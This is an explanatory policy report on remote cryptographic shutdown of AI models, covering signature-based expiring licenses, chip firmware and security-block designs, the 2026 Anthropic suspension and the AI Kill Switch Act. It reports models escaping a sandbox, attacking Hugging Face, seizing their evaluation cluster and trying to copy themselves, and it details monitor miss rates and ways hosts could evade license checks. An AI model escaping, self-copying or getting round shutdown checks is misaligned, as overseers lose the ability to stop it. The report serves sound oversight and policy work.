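# Remote Cryptographic Shutdown of Deployed AI Models: What It Assumes and Whether It Can Be Relied On

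## What remote shutdown means and what it requires

Remote cryptographic shutdown is a proposed way to stop AI models without physical access to the machines they run on. A model, or the chip it runs on, works only while it holds a valid permission from some authority, and the authority stops it by not issuing the next one. Some designs don't require sending the machine a message either, because the lack of a permission is enough to stop it. The policy question is whether a government, regulator or international body could rely on this to stop copies of a model that the people responsible for them no longer control.

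Remote shutdown works where a cooperative host controls every copy of the model, but cryptography is hardly needed in that case. Everywhere else, shutdown depends on further assumptions about the chips, the network, the people who hold the keys and how many copies exist, and a single false assumption can leave a copy running.

The question became practical in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Proposals for shutdown powers followed. They include a federal AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). They also include a Californian report, which has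 no legal force until legislators act on it (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

### Copies, hosts and authorities

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who holds the weights in readable form can run the model on suitable hardware. An instance is one copy of the model running on particular hardware. A popular model has many instances at once, and stopping one does not stop the others. The host is whoever controls the machines an instance runs on, which could be the developer, a cloud company, a hospital with its own servers, or a thief.

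A rogue instance is one that acts against the instructions of those responsible for it or runs where nobody authorized it to run. In the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI model did the former. It got past the restrictions of its sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A stolen copy is also rogue, even if it does exactly what its user asks, because nobody authorized it to run where it does. The governing authority is the body entitled to decide that instances must stop, whether a regulator, one government or a group of them.

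An agent needs both a model and a harness, the program that gives the model memory and tools and passes its output to other systems. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star that a harness may take only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. That seems too strong, since a harness does nothing without a model, so cutting it off from every capable model would also work. But that would be hard to do, and he is right that if one developer's model is disabled, the harness can still call a rival's.

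### How a machine checks a permission

The permission has to be something only the authority can produce but any chip can check. Digital signatures do this. The authority generates two matching numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign permissions. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not make one.

Here is the whole procedure with toy numbers. The authority's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. A chip whose permission is about to run out picks a random number, say 58301, and sends it to the authority with a request. The authority writes: "Chip 12 may run until noon; request 58301." A standard procedure, known to everyone, boils that text down to a short number, its hash; let the hash be 4. To sign, the authority raises 4 to the power of its private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

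4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The text and the signature travel to the chip, which cubes the signature (3 is the second part of the public key) and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4.

The chip also computes the hash of the text it received. This is 4 as well, so the chip accepts the message. Suppose the host changes "noon" to "midnight" on the way. The hash of the altered text is different, say 9, while the signature still gives 4, so the chip rejects the message. To forge a signature, the host would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. With a key this small, it could find that number, 15, in a few tries. Real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a method that would let ordinary computers find such a number in any useful time.

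The random number 58301 is a nonce, a number used once. Without it, a host could record a valid license and feed it to the chip again later, particularly if the host can also turn back the chip's clock. The chip compares the number in the license with the one it has just sent, so it can detect an old license.

The cryptography protects the message but not the machine that reads it, so a host who can replace the checking software with a line of code that always returns "valid" does not need to forge anything.

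The mathematics itself also comes with a recent caveat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on December 2 three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies added that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Experts consulted for Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms. For a shutdown scheme, the main difficulty would be chips already sold, because a failed signature method would have to be replaced on hardware the maker no longer holds. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that similar upgrades to government systems are not always easy, cheap or quick.

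Designers choose whether a machine that cannot complete the check keeps running (fails open) or halts (fails closed). Engineers wire industrial emergency stops to fail closed, so that a broken wire halts the equipment. An ordinary stop signal, by contrast, works only if it arrives and the machine acts on it. An expiring license is a signed permission to run for a limited time or amount of computation, so the machine stops when the license runs out unless the authority renews it.

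Railways have long used this idea in the dead man's pedal, which brakes the train when the driver lets go. But in the 2003 Waterfall disaster near Sydney, the driver had a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. To prevent this, modern trains sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake unless the driver makes a fresh response. The nonce similarly lets a chip distinguish a newly issued permission from an old one.

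### Who could halt the instance

Who can stop a given instance depends first of all on where it runs. Four situations cover most cases.

| Situation | Host | Who could halt the instance |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | The developer | The developer, by an ordinary command; a government, by ordering the developer to act |
| A customer or cloud company hosts it | The customer or the cloud company | Either of these; the developer only if the contract or the software leaves it some control |
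| The weights are public | Anyone who has downloaded them | Each host, for its own copy; a government that finds the machine and has power over its owner |
| Someone stole the weights, or the model copied itself | The thief, or the owner of a hijacked machine | The thief, who has no wish to; an unwitting owner or cloud company, after discovering the copy |

Shutdown is technically simple when the developer hosts the model. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the Arizona Daily Star that a kill switch for a building or data center "could be trivially easy", and could be as simple as pulling a plug. He doubts that companies would be willing to use it, because cutting off a data center stops everyone else's work there too, and a company that faces no liability for leaving the switch alone may have little reason to act. The host must also still control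 its computers. The July incident ended with OpenAI's agents taking over the cluster that ran their own evaluation, according to the summary that introduces the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in the lectures that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

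When a customer or cloud company sits between the developer and the model, the first problem is who has the authority to shut it down. IT Brew asks whether that should be the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Companies do have tools to cut off an agent's access. They can give each agent its own identity on a cloud platform and revoke that identity's access, or issue credentials that expire after a set time. These credentials resemble expiring licenses, but they control what the agent can reach, and the model keeps running after they expire.

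When weights are public, there is no central host. The developer can take down the download page, but this does nothing about the copies people already have. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report acknowledges a similar problem, that models already deployed on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Stolen and self-copied weights are even harder to shut down, because the host is hiding or does not know that it is a host. Permission built into the chip would add the most in these cases, but somebody also has every reason to get around it.

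### Four things called a kill switch

In public debate, "kill switch" refers to at least four different acts. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch and what it would shut off.

Stopping an instance ends the computation on the machines running it, but the weights stay in storage, and the host can load them again minutes later.

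Cutting users' access keeps them from reaching a model without stopping its computation. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes a US government order of this kind from June 2026. The order told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company, unable to verify nationality at scale, in effect withdrew them worldwide. Such an order need not affect the weights or any instance the developer runs for itself. A country can also block access at its own border, but people elsewhere would go on building and misusing the models. The British government raised this objection when it rejected a kill-switch amendment, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports.

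Disabling a chip stops whatever is running on it, rogue or not. Large models run across many chips, so disabling one may halt an instance, but only until the host replaces the chip or moves the weights to different hardware.

Deleting weights destroys a stored copy but does not by itself stop a running instance, which has its own copy loaded in the chips' memory. Deletion is permanent only if it reaches every backup and every copy held by others, and nobody can prove that no further copy exists.

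This distinction matters when writing rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that California recommends, among other things, that developers of large systems demonstrate they can shut down models in emergencies. A company could demonstrate that it can cut off access to a model without being able to stop every instance. Rogue copies require a stricter form of shutdown, in which the instance stops and does not restart on that machine or any other without new permission.

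### The seven conditions

Take the claim that cryptographic shutdown would have to support: the authority can reliably disable any rogue instance. Seven premises stand behind it.

1. Knowledge: the authority learns that an instance has gone rogue and can tell which machine, or which license, to refuse.
2. Coverage: every machine able to run the model falls under the scheme, wherever it stands and whoever owns it.
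3. No running without the check: neither the host nor the model itself can run the weights on those machines with the check removed, faked or skipped.
4. Halting when disconnected: a machine that cannot reach the authority halts once its current permission runs out.
5. Tamper detection: interference with the chip, its clock or its checking software halts the machine, or alerts the authority, before the instance gains anything by it.
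6. Sound key-holding: only the authority can sign permissions, and it does withhold them when it should.
7. Speed: the stopping delay, from the start of rogue behavior to the moment the instance halts, is shorter than the time the instance needs to do serious harm or to copy itself out of reach.

A developer that runs every copy of a model on its own machines only has to know that something is wrong, know where the copies are, and act fast enough. The other premises are needed when the host is absent or hostile and the chip has to carry out the shutdown instead.

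The claim is fragile because it includes the word "any", and because strength in one premise mostly doesn't make up for weakness in another. If the private key leaks, whoever has it can sign permissions indefinitely, even if the chips are flawless. If the keys are safe but the machines fail open, meaning they keep running when they lose contact, the host can avoid shutdown by unplugging the network cable. And even if everything works on every chip in the scheme, someone could still run the weights on a warehouse of older chips outside it.

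Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the seven premises holds with a probability of 95 percent (an invented figure), independently of the others, all seven hold with a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. The same is true of copies. If shutdown stops each copy with a probability of 99 percent, again independently, it stops all of 100 copies with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Real failures are not independent. A flaw in a chip design affects every chip of that design at once, and an adversary will look for the weakest premise instead of testing them at random. A surviving copy can also make more copies, so stopping 99 out of 100 may have only a temporary effect.

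If a premise fails, the scheme can still be useful, but it supports a weaker claim. For instance, if coverage fails, the authority may still be able to disable rogue instances on registered chips. That could be valuable if most of the suitable hardware is registered, but a government with only that ability should not plan as if it could stop any rogue instance.

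## Shutting a model down through the company that hosts it

When a developer runs a model on machines it controls, anyone who wants the model stopped can go to the developer. Users' requests travel over the internet to the developer's servers, which check the account and pass each request to the machines that hold the weights. The developer can reject requests at those servers or end the programs that run the model. Either takes only ordinary administrative commands, with no signed license or special chip. A government needs only the legal power to make the developer give those commands.

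The US government used such a power in June 2026, in the order that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, the company received a directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

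The directive did not cover American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It announced this the same day. The announcement doesn't give the hour access ended, but a Bloomberg Government article updated at 5:22pm Eastern the next day describes the shutoff as done, so the company needed a day at most, and probably much less.

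Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to restore access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. This implies that the suspension had also cut off customers on those platforms, so a developer can apparently withdraw a model that it sells through other companies' clouds.

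The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bove reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards with unusual prompts. The fear came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic obeyed but objected. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It argued that if such a narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, essentially no developer could release a new model. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The company had an obvious interest in these test results, and its statement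 partly supports the government's concern, because the company expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled on a technical fix and a set of security commitments. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after the company agreed to the commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

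### How far the case carries over to rogue models

The dispute was about what users might do with the two models. Nobody claimed that either model had gone rogue, and the dispute involved no stolen or escaped copy. The government knew which model it wanted withdrawn, the company knew where its copies were, and a delay of some hours did no harm because no attack was under way.

The order also ended access to the model without ending its computation. During the suspension, Anthropic trained its new classifier against the reported bypass, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the result. Both almost certainly had to run the model. Ending access is enough when the danger comes from outside users, but it would not help against a model that attacks from inside the developer's own network, as OpenAI's did in July, because such a model can keep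 running without customers.

Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A binding order produced the quick shutdown. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a request works only as long as the company agrees to it.

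The legal basis was also poorly suited to shutting a model down. Export controls govern what foreigners may receive, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their users. A developer with good controls could obey an identical order and still serve the model to Americans, so the order would be useless if the model itself were the danger.

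### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House to create a dedicated shutdown power. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill's text, which Lieu's office published in a draft dated July 13, would give the new power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency.

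The bill applies only to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's earnings, a newcomer whose first large model came out this spring would fall outside the law until next year at the earliest, however capable the model is. The Secretary could close this gap through the annual updates that the bill requires for both definitions.

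A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the computation by which a model produces its answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The text defines neither "stop inference" nor "shut down", so it's unclear what the last requirement adds to the first. Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days of enactment. The binding rule is due within 90 days, so companies may have to build the shutdown capability before the standards are published.

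In writing its rules, the department must consider steps milder than full shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Department and the country's intelligence chief. If the Secretary then found that there had been a "covered incident", the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would check the confirmation by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. Keeping the weights would preserve evidence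 and let the company restore the model if the alarm was false.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken one could keep a widely used system down for at least a week unless the Secretary answers early or a court intervenes.

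Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Whether the larger fine deters a company depends on the company's size. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine could be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and would cover each day's fine with three and a half hours of sales. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take a company to court, which might worry a very large company more than the fine.

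One loophole seems to have attracted little attention. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late form, but on a plain reading it would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed when it was needed, as long as the company repaired it in that time.

### Which incidents would count

Four kinds of event would allow the Secretary to issue an order:

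- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include altering its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

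Most of these can happen before anybody is hurt, which is a strength of the bill. But none of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", when people deliberately probe the system for dangerous behavior. Without some such exclusion, every test that found dangerous behavior would count as an emergency, and companies would have a reason to test less.

The sponsors claim in their press release that the bill addresses both the June suspension and the July attack on Hugging Face. The bill's text makes this doubtful for the July attack. OpenAI described that attack as part of an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a test and used a model the company had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it reaches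 the open internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

The June case fits even less well. Nobody had died, and no one accused the model of hiding anything or resisting shutdown. A jailbroken model does something its developer didn't intend, but at a user's request, and these users were researchers looking for weaknesses. So it's quite possible that the new emergency power would have been unavailable in both cases that inspired it. Congress could fix much of this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects anything outside the test.

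As of November 26, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, Broadband Breakfast reported. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a better position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party will control both chambers. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

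### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but it would let the companies decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared an open-ended mandate and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The revenue and training-cost thresholds in the House bill address most of this concern, but a prescription tool built on a large company's model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

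The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict AI development at a company whose actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could act before an incident occurs, including on a model that is still in testing. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them, and granting or revoking their access, Giella writes. The guidelines would help an authority identify which agent to stop and whom to contact.

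Outside Washington, neither California's recommendations nor the British kill-switch amendment on data centers has become law.

### The companies' own procedures

The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The company therefore has to respond first, and it can do so only if someone notices the incident.

OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule resembles a fail-closed system, since responders must stop the activity if they are in doubt. But people still have to carry out the pause, and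 software can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove that wait but also the person who might recognize a false alarm.

OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging if true, but the company made this judgment already knowing how the attack unfolded.

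In work reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times. Its average chance of catching an attack in a single run was therefore between 23 and 47 percent, and a real attacker may need only one run. Axios also reports the company's figure of 50 percent of malicious behavior caught, which presumably counts an attack as caught if the monitor detected it at least once. These attacks were designed to be hard to spot, and ordinary misbehavior may be easier to catch. Even so, an automatic shutdown that depended on this monitor would have failed to start in more than half of the runs.

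According to Giella, Bill Gates has argued that policymakers should require monitoring but not shutdown mechanisms, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Anthropic's numbers support his view that monitoring is the harder task. But his reason for not requiring shutdown mechanisms is less convincing after July, when OpenAI's agents reportedly took over the cluster that ran their own evaluation. In that situation, a company's ordinary commands may no longer work, and it would have to cut the power or the network instead.

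### Copies outside the company's machines

Suppose a model gains access to its own weights and sends a copy to a rented server abroad. Under the Kill Switch Act, the unauthorized access is a trigger, and the Secretary can order the developer to act. The developer stops every instance on its own machines, preserves the weights and confirms that it has done so. Auditors find no problems, even though the copy abroad is still running.

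The order doesn't bind the new host, who sells no access to the model and has earned nothing from it. The bill allows Homeland Security to investigate outside the United States where the law permits, so officials might find the server. They would then need the host, or the authorities of the country where the server is located, to shut it down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill wouldn't give the department direct access to servers or a universal switch.

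One could read the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" more broadly, as covering every copy anywhere, but a legal duty would not give a company the means to stop them all. An ordinary file of weights has no mechanism that lets its developer shut it down remotely, so a fine of $20 million a day would not make a company any more able to stop a copy on a stranger's hardware.

How much this matters depends on how likely such copies are. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Succeeding in making a working copy is much harder, since a large model needs expensive hardware to run on. Public weights are the more certain problem, because anyone with suitable machines can already run them. The bill probably doesn't cover a developer that only offers weights for download,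 as it provides no hosted service. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu ties the bill's urgency to "closed-weight models", whose developers don't release the weights.

Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, concludes that the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order reaches. Marlin adds that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the agent has broken into a network and left a way back in, another copy or a human attacker can still use it after the developer has shut down every instance.

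## Expiring licenses: how a chip stops when permission is withheld

An order to a company can't stop a stolen copy of a model, or one running on a machine without the owner's knowledge. In those cases, the chip itself has to stop.

### Why designers reject the stop signal

A stop command sent to a distant chip may never arrive, because whoever controls the machine also controls what reaches it. A host can unplug the network cable, block the command at a firewall, or keep the machine in a room that radio signals can't enter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects stop signals because nobody can reliably send one to chips in unknown places that their holders have shielded and kept off the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls expiring licenses the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

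With an expiring license, a host can't avoid shutdown by disconnecting the chip, because that also blocks renewals. The authority doesn't need to know where the chip is or get a reply from it. With a stop signal, the authority can't tell whether a silent chip has halted or never received the command.

If the host cooperates, a stop command can also halt a chip within seconds, while a licensed chip keeps running until its license expires. A sensible scheme would probably use both. Unlike with stop commands, an outage at the licensing authority would eventually halt machines that should have been allowed to keep running.

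Stop commands can also be abused, since anyone who steals or forges one can switch off other people's chips. Petrie and colleagues seem to have had a similar risk in mind when they designed their system's tamper response, which can permanently disable a chip. They keep it separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### From the crypto drip to the operating license

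Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a version of this for AI chips in June 2022. *Crypto-fed Computation* (Aguirre, 2022) describes a chip that idles by default and needs a steady stream of cryptographic keys to do more. Whoever supplies the keys can see how much computation each chip does, limit it, and end it by stopping the supply.

Aguirre wrote that this was not his area of expertise and offered several rough versions. In one, which needs no signatures, the maker picks a set of secret numbers, computes the hash of each and builds the hashes into the chip. The authority later reveals the secret numbers one at a time. The chip hashes each number it receives and unlocks a fixed amount of computation if the result matches a built-in hash. A host who reads the hashes out of the chip gains nothing, because nobody knows a practical way to recover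 a number from a good hash. The drawback is that the built-in hashes limit the total computation the chip can ever do.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took up the idea, credited Aguirre and called the supply of keys a "crypto drip". They added that the tokens could expire after a short time, which matters because a host could hoard tokens that never expire and use them after the drip stops. They compare the result to dangerous bacteria bred to depend on a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory. The scheme, which they list among research challenges, relies on chips that come with a mathematical proof that they obey their specification.

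In January 2024 two American research organizations turned the idea into policy proposals. Their main concern was chip smuggling, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A security module on the chip would block it from working without a current license. Many chips already contain much of what this requires, but manufacturers don't usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

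The other proposal came from RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how it divides a licensing system into three parts: the license, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. The choice of meter determines what the license limits. For instance, a meter on the links between chips would restrict models that run across many chips but not a small model that fits on one. The paper also mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their processors. This shows that a company can sell chips with locked features, though a customer who wants an extra feature is much less of a threat to the lock than a smuggler.

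The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed it, and a fuller account followed in April 2025. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in or out. This guarantee processor could require a license for all computation or only for certain kinds, such as very large training runs. It could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months, which would act as a second expiring permission.

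Under some of these proposals, a chip could keep working in a limited way after its license expires. Aguirre's chip would drop to "a small or zero fraction" of its normal capability, and a FlexHEG device could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses. Petrie and colleagues compare this basic set to a bill of rights for chip owners, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licenses. But a rogue model small enough to run within those limits would keep running without a license.

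### A license in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier paper by FlexHEG lead author James Petrie, aims for the simplest version that could work on existing chips. Its design needs only an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

A license is a small file, signed by the authority, that contains a chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. For example, if chip 12 has used licenses up to number 40, the authority might next issue license 41 for 10¹⁵ cycles.

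1. The chip starts up and verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It makes four checks. The license must be for chip 12, its number must be higher than 40, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number is not), and the signature must fit the authority's public key, which the firmware contains.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new license and refuses to compute.
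4. If license 41 passes, the chip permanently records that number as used. It then adds 10¹⁵ to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The chip records the license as used before it does any work. Otherwise, a host could cut the power just before the meter reached zero and present the same license again. As a result, honest owners lose whatever remains of a license when their chip loses power.

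A license for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 6.8 days at an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second. If the host slows the clock to one billion cycles per second, the same license lasts 11.6 days, although the chip does no more work in that time. The license therefore limits how much the chip computes, and an authority that wants the chip to halt by a particular date can't rely on the cycle count alone.

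Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track how long the chip has been in use. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree.

The design depends on several features of the chip:

| Feature | Purpose | Importance, in Petrie's view |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification, with protection against a return to older versions | Stops the host from loading firmware without the license check | High |
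| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change | Records used licenses and holds the chip's identity number | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start |
| Signed reports on the firmware version and licenses used | Show the authority that the host has installed the update and isn't hoarding licenses | Medium |
| More than one meter | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium |
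| Signs of tampering, or a response to it | Lets inspectors or the chip detect physical attacks | Medium |

Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, implies that it has the first two features. Petrie could not determine how much permanent memory is free. The most secure kind consists of tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore, and he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and the chip has 100, a license must last more than 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years. Every restart also uses up a license, so the average would have to be even longer, but an off-switch works better with short licenses.

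Petrie estimates that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and in the best case deploy it within a year. The update could also go to chips already sold, if their owners install it. An owner who plans to evade the scheme has no reason to install it, and he suggests requiring the update by law or making it a condition of the warranty or future purchases.

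### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker can defeat the whole check by defeating one program. The 2025 design instead spreads the decision across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Petrie estimates the design's size and strength from published circuits and reports no tests on a working chip.

Each block goes through the same procedure independently:

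1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the owner.
3. The authority signs a license for each nonce, and the chip passes each license back to the right block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If it is valid and fits the nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
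5. Each operation the block performs takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block stops performing them.

Those operations must be essential to the chip. A block might contain a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block stops switching, any computation that needs that route fails. Other blocks might perform addition. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits next to them.

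Computer security usually favors the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to close them all. Petrie argues that having thousands of blocks on a chip reverses this. That is true of attacks that deal with the blocks one at a time, such as cutting into the chip, but not of a design mistake, which is repeated in every block, or a stolen signing key, which would open every block at once. To guard against shared mistakes, he proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

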